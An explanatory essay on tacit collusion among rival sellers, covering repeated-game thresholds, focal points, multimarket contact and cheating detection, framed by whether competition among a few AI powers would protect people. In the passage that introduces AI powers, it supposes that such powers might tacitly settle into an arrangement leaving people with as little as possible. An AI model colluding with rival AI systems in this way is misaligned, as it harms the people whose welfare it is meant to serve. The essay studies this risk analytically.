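# Tacit collusion among rivals, and whether competition between a few AI powers would protect people

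## How competition protects customers, and what collusion takes from them

Tacit collusion occurs when rival sellers hold back from competing because each expects the others to retaliate, although they have made no agreement and may never have spoken. Economists study it mainly in oligopolies, markets with so few sellers that each must consider how the others will react. The outcome can look much like a monopoly. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, describes groups of firms that behave almost like a single dominant firm without needing to communicate at all.

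Tacit collusion matters because people often rely on rivalry among the powerful to protect them. Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on the Butcher, the Brewer, and the Baker* opens with Smith's hopeful view from *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), that tradesmen provide our dinner out of self-interest, not benevolence. Harper's' *Smith on the Conspiracies of Tradesmen* (2008) quotes his warning that people of the same trade seldom meet without the conversation ending in "a conspiracy against the public". In tacit collusion, they reach the same result without meeting.

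### Two sellers and a hundred customers

Suppose two sellers, A and B, offer the same good, and each unit costs them $2 to make. A hundred customers want one unit each and would pay up to $10 for it. They see both prices and buy from the cheaper seller; if the prices are equal, half go to each. Either seller could supply all hundred.

If both sellers charge $10, each sells 50 units at a profit of $8 and earns $400. The customers pay what the good is worth to them, so they gain nothing from buying it. If A then drops its price to $9.99, all hundred customers buy from A, which earns 100 × $7.99 = $799, and B earns nothing. B's best reply is $9.98, which earns it $798, and A's best reply to that is $9.97. The price keeps falling until it is within a cent or two of $2, where a further cut adds no profit. At $2.02, for example, each seller earns $1, and a seller who alone cut to $2.01 would also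 earn $1. Rounded to the nearest dollar, the price ends at $2, and the sellers earn nothing beyond their costs. The customers get for $2 something they value at $10, a gain of 100 × $8 = $800.

| Prices in one round | A earns | B earns | Customers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2 | $0 | $0 | $800 |
| Both charge $6 | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| Both charge $10 | $400 | $400 | $0 |
| A charges $9.99, B charges $10 | $799 | $0 | $1 |

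Every row shares out the same $800. What differs is who gets it.

The *competitive price* is $2, where no seller gains by changing its own price when they play the game once. A seller who charges more loses every customer, and one who charges less sells at a loss. Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium, and they call a game in which sellers compete by setting prices a Bertrand game. The *monopoly price* is $10, which gives the sellers the highest combined profit. A single owner of both shops would choose it, since nobody buys at $10.01. Any price above the competitive one is *supracompetitive*, whatever the cause.

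Both sellers prefer the $10 row to the $2 row, but whatever price B picks, as long as it is more than a few cents above cost, A does better by going just below it. The same holds for B. Harrington (2019) writes in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* that competing firms "leave money on the table", because their profits would rise if they all raised their prices together. In a single round, two self-interested sellers have no way to get that extra profit.

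The example is simpler than most markets in a way that makes collusion look less harmful. Because every customer will pay $10, a high price only moves money from customers to sellers. Suppose instead that fifty of the customers would pay no more than $5. The two sellers would make a total profit of $300 by selling to everyone at $5, but $400 by selling to the other fifty at $10, so $10 is still the monopoly price. But now fifty people go without something that costs $2 to make and is worth $5 to them. Nobody receives the $150 they would have gained at the competitive price, which economists call a deadweight loss.

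### What changes when the sellers meet again

Real sellers set prices week after week. Suppose A and B have both been charging $10 and A considers cutting its price to $9.99. That would be a *deviation*, in which one rival breaks the common line to gain at the other's expense. A would make an extra $399 this week, but B would notice that its customers had gone. If B responded by charging $2 from then on, A would lose the $400 it would otherwise have earned in every later week. B's move is the *punishment*, the response that makes a deviation unprofitable.

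Ivaldi and his co-authors explain that a threat of this kind has to meet two conditions. The loss must be big enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, and once someone has cheated, the others must find it in their own interest to carry out the punishment. Returning to $2 for good easily meets the second condition, because $2 is the competitive price and neither seller can do better alone while the other charges it. Harsher punishments are harder to carry out. If B's response to a deviation were for both sellers to charge $1 for a week and then return to $10, each would lose $50 that week, and each would accept the loss only because it is the way back to $400 a week. Punishment can also single out the offender. In a European case against the shipping company Compagnie Maritime Belge, the argument was that shipping lines had chartered "fighting ships" to run head to head against one rival's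 vessels.

Whether A gives in to temptation depends on how much next week counts. Economists write this as the *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a profit one period later is worth today. If the periods are years and money earns 5% interest, a seller needs only $381 now to have $400 in a year, so δ is 1/1.05, or about 0.95. A profit two years off counts for δ², about 0.91 of its face value, and so on. Interest is not the only reason to discount. A seller who may be out of business by next year should give next year's profits less weight still. With δ near 0, A takes the $799 and lets the future look after itself; with δ high enough, the price war costs more than the deviation brings in and A stays at $10. (The next section derives how high is high enough.)

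So neither seller needs a contract or a court. Harrington compares collusion to a contract that enforces itself. The sellers impose the penalty, and each keeps to the terms because doing so is profitable. Firms can also stop competing over things other than price, and Harrington's examples include quality, service, capacity, advertising and investment. A and B could also split the town, with each selling to its own fifty customers at $10 and staying out of the other's streets. They would earn the same $400, and a customer who looked for a better offer would not find another seller.

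### Silent understandings, talked-over agreements and plain high prices

A and B could meet or write to each other and agree to charge $10. That is an *explicit cartel*, in which rivals hold back under an agreement they have discussed. Or A could post $10 without talking to B, B could match it, and both could keep that price because each can guess what would follow a cut. That is tacit collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper on AI systems that make market decisions, cites the standard textbook case of a petrol station that silently matches the prices of the station opposite.

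Customers lose the same $800 whether sellers collude explicitly or tacitly, but the law punishes explicit cartels and largely leaves tacit collusion alone. Harrington quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote that the main US statute "does not require sellers to compete" and only forbids them to agree not to. In ordinary speech "collusion" suggests a plot, and Ivaldi and his colleagues remark that "tacit coordination" might be the better term for lawyers. Economists kept "collusion" because the tacit and explicit kinds lead to similar prices.

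High prices alone don't prove either kind of collusion. Harrington gives the example of a price floor. If sellers persuade the government to forbid any price under $6, A and B charge $6 and earn $200 each because the law stops them from going lower, not because they fear each other. Prices can also be high because sellers' goods differ, which often puts the competitive price well above cost. A café next to the station can charge more than one ten minutes away and still be pricing as competitively as it can. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studies pricing algorithms in a simulated market where the two products are imperfect substitutes. The competitive price in that market is about 47% above cost, and the monopoly markup is roughly twice as large.

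Sellers can also charge too much by mistake. If neither A nor B has ever tried a price below $10, they may not know that a cut would raise their profits. Calvano and his co-authors insist on distinguishing this from collusion. The distinction matters in practice because a mistaken seller can discover the error by trying a lower price once, after which prices fall. A firm would also soon discard pricing software that missed such easy profits. Colluding sellers already know what a price cut would bring and have decided against it.

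Harrington defines collusion by the strategies behind the price: the sellers reward one another for keeping the price high and punish any seller that cuts it. The test is what would happen if one seller cut its price. If the rival would start a price war that wiped out the gain, and the expectation of that war keeps the price high, the sellers are colluding. If nothing much would happen, something else is keeping the price high. An outsider who sees only a steady $10 price cannot tell which is true, because under collusion the punishment never has to take place.

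### The collusion index

Researchers who run pricing experiments need a number for how far a market has moved from competition towards monopoly. The usual one is

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

where each profit is per seller. Δ is 0 when profits are at the competitive level and 1 when they are at the monopoly level. Calvano and his co-authors call it the average profit gain, while *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) uses the name that fits its purpose better, the collusion index. For A and B the competitive profit is $0 and the monopoly profit is $400. If both charge $6, each earns $200, and Δ = (200 − 0) / (400 − 0) = 0.5. Prices below the competitive level make it negative: if both charged $1 they would lose $50 each, and Δ would be −0.125.

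The index measures how much the sellers earn but not why, so a $6 price floor and a tacit understanding to charge $6 both score 0.5. A market that spends half its weeks at $10 and the other half in a price war at $2 also scores 0.5. In the week when A undercuts B by a cent, average profit is $399.50 and Δ is 0.999, although the understanding between them has just collapsed. A high Δ is stronger evidence of collusion if it persists over many rounds and if someone has also checked how the sellers respond to a deviation.

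Small values also need careful interpretation. Calvano and his co-authors let their algorithms choose from fifteen prices, none exactly the competitive one, so two sellers who settled on the nearest price above it would already score about 0.12.

Some studies, such as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), calculate the index from prices instead of profits. For A and B the two versions give the same result, because the number of units sold is the same at every price up to $10. The results can differ a lot when customers drift away as prices rise. In the market of Calvano and his co-authors, the unit cost is 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. At 1.70, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, the price version of the index is 0.5, but their demand formula gives about 0.7 for the profit version. The profit version is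 higher because profits climb quickly just above the competitive price and flatten out near the monopoly price. Two studies can therefore report quite different figures for the same market behaviour.

### Why the customers are a third party

In the $2 row of the table, the customers have everything, though nobody set out to give it to them. A cut its price to take B's customers, and B cut its price to get them back. The customers are a *third party*, meaning anyone who is affected by how rivals treat one another but has no part in their dealings.

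The philosopher Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, sees competition in general as working this way. Sellers would all be better off without price competition, but society keeps them competing because outsiders benefit. On this view, antitrust law exists to stop sellers from escaping competition by colluding. Heath finds the same pattern in sport. If all the runners in a race train equally hard, the most gifted still wins, so the runners as a group might sensibly agree to train less. In the film *Chariots of Fire*, British athletes share such an unspoken norm and are indignant at an outsider who trains in earnest. The spectators, who get a better race as a result, side with the outsider.

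Rivalry helps outsiders only when the way to win is to offer them something. Heath contrasts training with doping, which has the same competitive logic but ruins athletes' health. He also cites the skater Tonya Harding, whose entourage had her main rival attacked in 1994. He argues that the difference comes from the rules and has little to do with the competitors' intentions. Two sellers who could burn down each other's shops would still be rivals, but their customers would not get the $2 price.

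A and B also have no reason to preserve this protection if they find that they can each earn $400, even though the customers lose $800. The customers' only remaining protection is that they can refuse to buy. That keeps the price from going above $10, but it guarantees only that the customers end up no worse off than if they had bought nothing.

AI powers are highly capable AI systems, or companies or states acting through them, strong enough that their rivals must take them into account. If a few of them came to hold most of the influence over how people live, people would be in roughly the same position as the hundred customers. Each power might keep competing for people's favor because a rival would otherwise win it, or the powers might settle, with or without an explicit agreement, into an arrangement that leaves people with as little as possible. The two-seller example leaves open what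 would correspond to the price, what it would mean for one AI power to undercut another, and whether people would still have anything to sell or withhold.

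## The case that a few lasting rivals will settle without a word

The nineteenth-century economists who first wrote about markets with two sellers usually assumed that each seller took the other's price or output as fixed. On that assumption, A and B undercut each other down to $2, and neither notices that the other has answered every cut.

The Harvard economist Edward Chamberlin, in *Duopoly* (1929), thought that sellers who behaved like this were failing to look after their own interests. When there are only a few sellers, each can see that its price cut takes customers from the others, and Chamberlin called it "idle to suppose" that they would accept the loss "without retaliation". A seller who expects its rival to match a cut therefore compares what it earns when both charge the old price with what it earns when both charge the new one. A earns $400 if both charge $10 and $399.50 if both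 charge $9.99, so it leaves its price alone, and B does the same. Chamberlin concluded that any fairly small number of sellers would charge the monopoly price. He denied that they had agreed to anything, even tacitly, because the situation forces each seller to consider what the other will do.

This went against most opinion at the time. That same year, Hotelling (1929) reported that nearly every author since Cournot, who founded the theory in 1838, had thought competition between two sellers was inherently unstable. Hotelling offered a more stable equilibrium, which he said could break down only if the sellers came to an "express or tacit understanding". Chamberlin took this exception to be the normal result.

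*Oligopoly, Mutual Dependence and Tacit Collusion* (Chirat and Guicherd, 2021) traces how Chamberlin's colleagues at Harvard took up the idea. John Kenneth Galbraith used it in 1936 to explain why industrial prices had held up better than farm prices during the Great Depression. He argued that there were too many farmers for them to consider one another, while a few manufacturers could behave "as though there was but one". Steady prices alone are weak evidence of tacit collusion, and Galbraith also discussed other reasons for them, such as the cost of changing prices. Moses Abramovitz, another economist in this debate, wrote that tacit collusion was one possible outcome when sellers were few, and not always a stable one.

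Chirat and Guicherd also point out that Chamberlin gave no formal proof. He believed the price would drop straight from the monopoly level to the competitive one once there were too many sellers, but he gave no way to work out how many that was. His argument is also vague about timing. A gains nothing if B matches the cut immediately, but if B needs a week to respond, A earns $799 in that week, and it's no longer obvious that A should leave the price alone.

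### Weighing one good week against all the later ones

In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) studied supergames, in which the same players repeat one game without end. The games are non-cooperative, meaning that no court or contract binds the players. Suppose A and B each charge $10 as long as everyone has always charged $10, but switch to $2 forever if anyone ever charges less. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. Friedman showed that if players care enough about the future, rules of this kind can sustain any outcome that leaves each of them better off than the equilibrium of the game played once.

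For A and B we can work out how much they must care. If A stays at $10, it earns $400 this week, and the same again every later week. Discounted by δ for each week of waiting, the whole stream is worth

400 + 400δ + 400δ² + … = 400 / (1 − δ).

(Call the sum S. Everything after the first term is S again, one week later, so S = 400 + δS, which gives the formula.) If A undercuts by a cent, it earns about $800 this week and nothing afterwards. Staying pays when

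400 / (1 − δ) ≥ 800, which means δ ≥ 1/2.

If δ is 0.4, the stream is worth $667, so A takes the $800. If δ is 0.6, it is worth $1,000, so A keeps its price at $10.

Now let n equal sellers share the hundred customers. Each earns 800/n a week at the high price, but one that undercuts still gets the whole $800. The condition becomes (800/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 800, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

If δ reflects nothing except interest, the same condition puts a ceiling of 1/(n − 1) on the interest rate per period.

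| Equal sellers | Each earns per period at $10 | An undercutter earns, once | Lowest δ that sustains $10 | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $400 | $800 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | $267 | $800 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | $160 | $800 | 0.80 | 25% |
| 10 | $80 | $800 | 0.90 | 11% |

An extra seller makes collusion harder because each seller has more customers to steal and a smaller profit to lose in the price war. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, where δ is 0.6, two sellers can hold the monopoly price but three would have to sell at cost.

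The $800 cancels out of the inequality, so the size of the market makes no difference. Neither does the price the sellers are trying to hold, because at $6 both the gain from undercutting and the loss afterwards are half what they are at $10. In this market the sellers can therefore sustain either every price up to $10 or nothing above cost. Ivaldi and his co-authors warn that this sharp break comes from the simplicity of the example. More realistic markets have a middle range where more patient sellers can sustain somewhat higher prices.

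### How often prices change, and whether the game has an end

The δ in these formulas covers the time a rival needs to respond, so it depends on how often sellers can change their prices. Suppose money earns 5% a year. If A and B could set prices only once every fifteen years, a dollar at the next opportunity would be worth 48 cents today. That makes δ 0.48, which is below the threshold of 0.50, so they would compete. With yearly prices δ is 0.95, which is high enough for as many as 21 equal sellers to sustain collusion. With weekly prices it is about 0.999, which is high enough for more than a thousand.

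Frequent repricing helps collusion because rivals can start a price war sooner, leaving a cheater less time to profit from the extra customers. Customers can sometimes weaken collusion by placing large, infrequent orders. Ivaldi and his colleagues describe how the US government bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion among the suppliers. A big order gives each supplier more to gain by undercutting today, and the others can't retaliate soon because the next order is a long way off.

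The rivals also have to last. Suppose A and B know that the market will close after week 52. In week 52 they have no later profit to lose, so both cut their prices. Both can foresee this in week 51, so keeping the price high that week earns no reward and they cut then too. The same reasoning runs back to the first week, but only if both sellers know the end date. If there is only a chance each period that the market will close, the sellers discount the future a bit more and the argument for $10 still holds. With yearly prices, 5% interest and a one-in-ten chance of closure each year, δ falls from 0.95 to 0.86, which is still high enough for seven equal sellers to keep the price at $10.

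Growth, by contrast, makes collusion easier when something keeps new sellers out. If the market grows by a fraction g each period, next period's profit counts for (1 + g)δ, and the threshold for two sellers falls to 1 / (2(1 + g)), or 0.42 at 20% growth. Ivaldi and his co-authors note that competition authorities often treat growth as an obstacle to collusion, and think this is probably because growing markets attract new sellers.

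### Almost anything can last

Friedman's result belongs to a family that game theorists call folk theorems, because many of them knew the original version in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a strong version in 1986 for players who discount the future. It covers every division of profits that the players can actually produce and that gives each of them more than the worst the others can force on it. If δ is close enough to 1, there are strategies that sustain that division, with threats that the players would really carry out. (With three or more players the proof needs a further condition, which makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment.)

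The worst B can do to A is charge $2 or less, which leaves A with nothing. So the theorem covers any split of up to $800 a week in which both earn something. They could earn $400 each, or charge $6 and earn $200 each. A could also earn $600 and B $200, as long as δ is at least 0.75, because B's smaller share makes it more tempted to cheat.

Charging $2 forever is also an equilibrium, since neither seller can gain by being the only one to change its price. This holds however patient the sellers are, so even two perfectly patient sellers may compete indefinitely without either making a mistake.

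The theorem therefore shows that tacit collusion is possible, but gives no reason to think it's likely. Ivaldi and his colleagues say that theory is little help in predicting whether a particular industry will settle on a collusive outcome, or which one. Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2021) likewise point out in *Estimating the Potential Effect of Multi-Market Contact on the Intensity of Competition* that sellers must satisfy the inequality for a high price to last, but may still compete when they do. The thousand sellers with weekly prices satisfy it easily, yet hardly anyone would expect them to arrive at the monopoly price without communicating.

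Those who expect collusion must also explain how sellers choose among the possible outcomes. They start from the fact that A and B both know they each earn nothing at $2 and $400 at $10. If either seller can find a cheap way to move them both from $2 to $10, it has good reason to try.

### Finding the same price without talking

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that people who need to make matching choices without talking can often do so by picking whatever stands out, which he called a focal point. In a 1990 experiment, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked people to name a year or an English city. Many gave their birth year or home town. When the experimenters paid people for giving the same answer as an anonymous partner, most chose 1990 and London.

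For A and B the obvious price is $10, since every customer will pay that much and nobody will pay more. In a real market the sellers may know much less about what customers will pay, and may settle on a round number, last year's price or the manufacturer's list price. None of these needs to be the monopoly price. Schelling's idea explains how sellers can arrive at the same price without talking, but not how high that price will be.

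Rivals can coordinate through a shared pricing formula as well as through a single price. In the American steel and cement industries of the 1930s, sellers calculated delivered prices from common "basing points". Chirat and Guicherd explain that two mills in different places would quote a customer the same price, and the customer would pay "phantom freight", a charge for transport that never took place. Economists argued for years over whether this was an agreement. According to a report on the steel industry in 1937, the system allowed sellers to collude. Simple prices also make cheating easier to see. Ivaldi and his co-authors mention accusations that record companies used only a few price categories for this reason, instead of pricing each disc separately.

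Price leadership can move rivals from a low price to a high one. Suppose A and B are both charging $2, and on Monday A raises its price to $10. B now has all the customers, but earns nothing from them at $2. It can charge $9.99 and earn $799 this week, after which A will go back to $2, or it can match A and earn $400 every week. If δ is above 1/2, B does better by matching. A has risked very little, because it was earning nothing at $2. A petrol station that silently matches a price rise at the station opposite is doing the same thing as B.

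Raising the price first costs more when the competitive price leaves some profit, as it does when the sellers' goods differ. A then loses money until B follows. B may also think A's costs have gone up, and simply keep the extra customers. But A's loss lasts only a few weeks and may be followed by years of gains, so sellers who can change prices quickly can afford to try several times. I think this is the best reason to expect more collusion than the folk theorem alone would suggest.

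Tacit collusion is harder when there are more sellers and when they differ more from one another. If A has lower costs than B, they may want different prices, and an equal split of customers may no longer seem natural to either. Ivaldi and his colleagues observe that when the goods differ, it may be unclear what counts as a breach of the understanding. A rival that improves its product without changing the price has arguably cut the price, and a Christmas promotion may or may not be within the spirit of the understanding. In laboratory markets, people collude more in pairs than in groups of three or four.

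### Short, harsh price wars

The grim trigger is a crude threat, because a single price cut ends the high price for good. It can also be too mild when goods differ, because sellers still earn something at the competitive price and the threat of returning to it may not deter a cut. The economist Dilip Abreu showed in the 1980s that sellers can often sustain higher prices with a more severe but much shorter punishment. They all charge a very low price for a while, even at a loss, and then return to the high price.

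Suppose A and B sell somewhat different goods and δ is 0.5. Each earns $400 a week at the high price and $200 at the competitive price, and a seller who undercuts alone earns $700 for one week.

- Under the grim trigger, staying is worth 400 / (1 − 0.5) = $800. Cheating brings $700 now and $200 in every later week, which is worth 700 + 200 = $900. The high price collapses.
- Under a short war, a cut leads to one week in which both sellers charge so little that each loses $250, and then both go back to the high price. From the start of the war, the future is worth −250 + 400 = $150. Cheating now brings 700 + 0.5 × 150 = $775, which is less than $800. The high price holds.

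The sellers must also be willing to take part in the price war. Suppose a seller who refused, and set its most profitable price for that week, could earn $50 against its rival's very low price. Under Abreu's scheme, a refusal starts the war again the following week, so refusing is worth 50 + 0.5 × 150 = $125. Taking part is worth more, $150, because refusing delays the return to $400 a week.

In the original example, where the goods are identical, Abreu's scheme does not lower the threshold of 0.50. A return to $2 already leaves a cheater with no profit, and no seller can be kept at a loss for long, since it can always stop selling. The scheme is also hard to carry out without talking, because the sellers have to guess the same low price and the same date for raising it again.

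*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) raises a different problem. If a price war hurts both sellers, once A has cheated, both would do better to forgive and start again at $10. A can foresee this, so the threat of a price war no longer deters it. The paper finds that in many games the chance to renegotiate reduces how much cooperation players can sustain. The objection seems weaker for rivals who cannot talk, because they would have to arrange forgiveness by guesswork too. All these schemes also assume that sellers can see a price cut soon after it happens, which secret discounts would prevent.

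### Rivals who meet in many markets

Large companies often face the same rivals in several places or lines of business. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) showed that this does not necessarily help them collude, even though a company that cheats in one market can expect retaliation in all of them. Suppose A and B compete in ten identical towns. If cheating in one town would start a price war in all ten, A may as well cheat in all ten at once. It then gains ten times as much and loses ten times as much, so the threshold is still 0.50. The economist Sørgard's lecture notes set out this "irrelevance result" for the case where the companies have the same technology, the markets are identical and the discount factor is the same everywhere.

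Contact across markets starts to matter when the markets differ. Ivaldi and his co-authors describe a case where A and B are alone in one market and face a third seller, C, in another. Suppose the markets are two towns of a hundred customers each, and δ is 0.62. Two sellers can hold $10 at that δ, but three who split a town equally can't, because their threshold is 0.67. C will stay at $10 only if it has at least 38% of the second town, so A and B let it have 38 customers and take 31 each.

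| | A earns per week at $10 | What that is worth over time | What A earns by undercutting, once |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | $400 | $1,053 | $800 |
| Second town | $248 | $653 | $800 |
| Both towns together | $648 | $1,705 | $1,600 |

If A and B competed only in the second town, A would cheat. But cheating there would also end the $10 price in the first town. A's net loss from cheating in the first town is larger than its net gain from cheating in the second, so it does better by staying at $10 in both. B is in the same position. Customers in the second town therefore pay $10 because the two firms also compete in the first. This holds for any δ between 0.60 and 0.67.

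The irrelevance result can also fail if companies value an extra dollar less when they are already doing well. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, argues that taxes, managers' incentives and imperfect financial markets tend to make them do so. For such a company, losing the profits of ten markets at once is more than ten times as bad as losing the profits of one, so contact helps collusion even when the markets are identical.

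The evidence is mixed, but Eizenberg and his co-authors say that earlier studies generally found that contact between rivals across several markets raised prices. In *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* (2014), Ciliberto and Williams estimate that airlines that share few routes do not cooperate on fares, while those that share many coordinate almost perfectly. Extra contact made a difference only where airlines already had little or moderate contact. In *Market Power and Multimarket Contact* (1998), Fernández and Marín found evidence that Spanish hotel companies shift market power from one market to another, as Bernheim and Whinston predicted.

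Eizenberg and colleagues studied packaged hummus and instant coffee in Israel, where the same two companies lead both markets. They estimated how much this overlap could let the companies raise prices, whether or not they did so, and found a small effect. Overlap helps companies keep prices high most when each is tempted to undercut in the market where the other finds it easier to hold back. They suggest that the effect was small partly because the two companies lacked this balance.

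Rivals that operate in several markets can also collude by staying out of each other's. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) extends Bernheim and Whinston's model to let companies enter and leave markets, and finds that they can sustain such an arrangement. Norman finds cases where companies that could enter each other's markets profit from an understanding not to. The threat of retaliation behind this understanding is easier to carry out than most, because a company can readily see when a rival enters its market.

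## The case that rivals will cheat on one another

The threat of a price war deters a seller from undercutting its rivals only if it expects them to find out. If A undercuts B in the open, B loses all its customers and knows why. But most real sellers gain and lose a few customers every week for many reasons, and they can give discounts without telling their rivals. In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), the Chicago economist George Stigler assumed that a few sellers would like to act together as a monopolist, and argued that they so often fail mainly because they have trouble finding out what their rivals really charge.

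### Discounts that nobody announces

Suppose A keeps its public price at $10 but quietly offers five of B's customers the good for $9. A now earns $435 a week instead of $400. B has 45 customers instead of 50, and may put that down to chance. If B never finds out what happened, A keeps gaining $35 a week, and no value of δ gives it a reason to stop. If B does the same to A, each sells 45 units at $10 and five at $9, earns $395 a week, and is tempted to offer a few more discounts. More and more customers then pay less than $10, without a price war.

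Stigler thought the best protection against cheating was to fix each seller's share of the market, since a seller who has to hand back any extra business gains nothing by winning it. Sellers could also assign each customer to one of them. But both methods leave evidence that antitrust authorities can easily find, so he asked what sellers can do without them.

Sellers learn little about rivals' discounts by asking customers. A buyer may reveal a discount in the hope that another seller will match it, but will learn to keep quiet if the discount disappears each time. Buyers also make up offers to test sellers. A seller suspected of cutting prices can deny it, blame a disobedient employee, or hide the cut in another term of the deal. But a discount is only worth giving if it wins customers, and the seller can't hide those gains. So sellers have to infer price cuts from where customers go.

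*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this statistical problem to a dice game in which the die may be crooked. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds may blame bad luck for losing 20 out of 50, but not for losing 400 out of 1,000. With an honest die, the chance of losing at least 20 rounds in 50 is about 8%. The chance of losing at least 40 in 100 is about 2%, and the chance of losing at least 400 in 1,000 is practically zero.

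Stigler calculated how much business a cheater could win before its rivals became suspicious, using a threshold that chance alone would cross about one time in ten. With ten sellers, a hundred customers, and a 90% chance that each customer returns to its usual seller, a cheater can take about 5% in extra sales from each rival, or nearly 50% in all. With four hundred customers, the total falls to about 22%, because random variation is proportionally smaller. If the nine rivals pool what they know about the hundred customers, the cheater can gain only about 29%. But one of the sellers supplying the information may be the cheater, and pooling requires the sellers to talk, which moves them towards an explicit cartel.

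The theory predicts that small customers will pay the collusive price while large ones, such as chain stores, get secret discounts, because a seller who gives many discounts is likely to be found out. If a rival has a 1% chance of hearing about each discount, a seller who gives a hundred of them has a 63% chance of exposure, and one who gives a thousand is almost certain to be exposed. Collusion should work especially well against governments that open sealed bids in public, because every bidder then learns what the others offered. It should work badly in the construction industry, where the buyers keep changing and a seller has no regular customers to lose.

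Stigler called his evidence "fairly favorable" but not strong. Among eight steel products in 1939, cold-rolled strip had the most dispersed production, and its buyers paid 8.8% less than the list price on average. Buyers of structural shapes, the most concentrated product, paid only 3.2% less. But buyers of cold-finished bars paid just 0.9% less, although many mills made the bars. He also warned that the published history of conspiracies, which is full of secret price cutting and collapse, is biased because conspiracies that hold together are less likely to come to light.

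If he was right, cheating protects customers who buy enough to be worth a private deal, but does little for a large number of small customers, any of whom could reveal the deal to rival sellers.

### How long a cheater can go unseen

Sellers may also find out about cheating, but late. Suppose n equal sellers charge $10, and one of them undercuts and takes all the customers for k weeks before the others respond with a permanent price war. The cheater earns

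800 + 800δ + … + 800δ^(k−1) = 800(1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ),

and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price is worth (800/n) / (1 − δ). Staying pays when 1/n ≥ 1 − δ^k, which means

δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With k = 1 this is the threshold for sellers who respond the next week. A longer delay raises it quickly.

| Equal sellers | Lowest δ if k = 1 | Lowest δ if k = 4 | Lowest δ if k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
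| 4 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Collusion can still survive long delays in detecting cheating if interest at 5% a year is the only reason to discount the future. Two sellers could sustain $10 even if each needed fourteen years to notice the other's cheating, four sellers could with a delay of nearly six years, and ten could with a delay of about two. The formula also overstates the gain from cheating, since a seller who takes every customer in town will soon be noticed. Delay matters much more when something else makes the future worth less, or when the cheating is small enough never to be detected.

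Sellers who post their prices publicly can shorten the delay further. If A and B use software that checks each other's price every hour, k is a matter of hours, at least for the posted price. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that detection depends on how much sellers can infer, whether or not they see prices directly. When demand is steady, a seller can tell from its own sales that a rival has undercut it. Trade associations can help by publishing figures, especially for individual companies, though even detailed figures are of little use if they come out long after the event. None of this reveals a private discount, the kind of cheating that worried Stigler.

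### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter, in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), turned Stigler's detection problem into a theory of how a cartel behaves over time. In their model, sellers choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. Each seller sees the price and its own output, but not the others' output. A low price may mean that someone has produced too much, or only that demand is weak.

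Under a grim trigger, the first weak week would end the high price for good. Green and Porter's sellers use a milder rule. When the market price falls below an agreed trigger price, they all return to competitive output for a fixed time, then cut production again. A seller that produces too much earns more that week but makes a price war more likely. The rule works if the added risk offsets the gain.

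In this model no seller ever cheats, and they all know it. When the price drops, every seller can work out that weak demand is the cause, but they start a price war anyway. If they excused low prices because no one had cheated, overproducing would no longer carry any risk, and they would start doing it. Each seller also does best to join the price war once it expects the others to return to competitive output.

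Ivaldi and colleagues give a simpler version by the economist Jean Tirole, which fits A and B. Suppose each sees only its own price and sales, and that in some weeks no customers turn up at all. A seller who sells nothing can't tell such a week from one in which its rival has undercut it. So after any week without sales, both charge $2 for a while and then return to $10. The war has to be long enough to make cheating unprofitable, but the sellers don't want it any longer than that, because sooner or later bad luck will set it off. For δ = 0.9, the condition they derive gives these results:

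| Chance that no customers come in a week | Shortest price war that deters cheating | Share of weeks at $10 | Profit kept, compared with $10 and no wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 weeks | 83% | 85% |
| 20% | 2 weeks | 71% | 75% |
| 30% | 4 weeks | 45% | 52% |
| 40% | 8 weeks | 24% | 33% |

Once the chance exceeds about 44%, no price war is long enough to deter cheating, and the price stays at $2. So uncertainty can protect customers even when neither seller cheats. Customers pay $2 during the price wars, and they pay it more often when the sellers can tell less about each other.

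Green and Porter's conclusion favors the other side, because in their model price wars keep the cartel going. Economists had usually taken a sudden price war as a sign that a cartel had broken down, and some argued that regulators need not act in industries where this kept happening. In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week and each war lasts ten weeks, so the industry goes through about one price war a year and colludes for the other forty weeks. They chose figures close to Porter's estimates for an American railroad cartel of the 1880s.

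The sellers in Green and Porter's model, however, have to share a fairly complicated rule, including a trigger price and a date for ending the price war. Green and Porter say sellers could logically reach such an understanding without discussion, but they find it more natural to assume an explicit agreement. They also assume that the industry is stable and that sellers cannot single out a suspect for punishment. Their argument is therefore better evidence that explicit cartels can survive uncertainty than that tacit collusion can.

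### The temptation of a busy week

Changes in demand also affect collusion, even when every seller can see them. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), Rotemberg and Saloner note that the gain from cheating depends on this week's customers, while the punishment costs the cheater its profits in later weeks. If demand goes up and down at random, a busy week makes cheating more profitable without making the punishment any worse. Sellers who want to keep colluding can reduce the temptation by lowering the price while demand is high.

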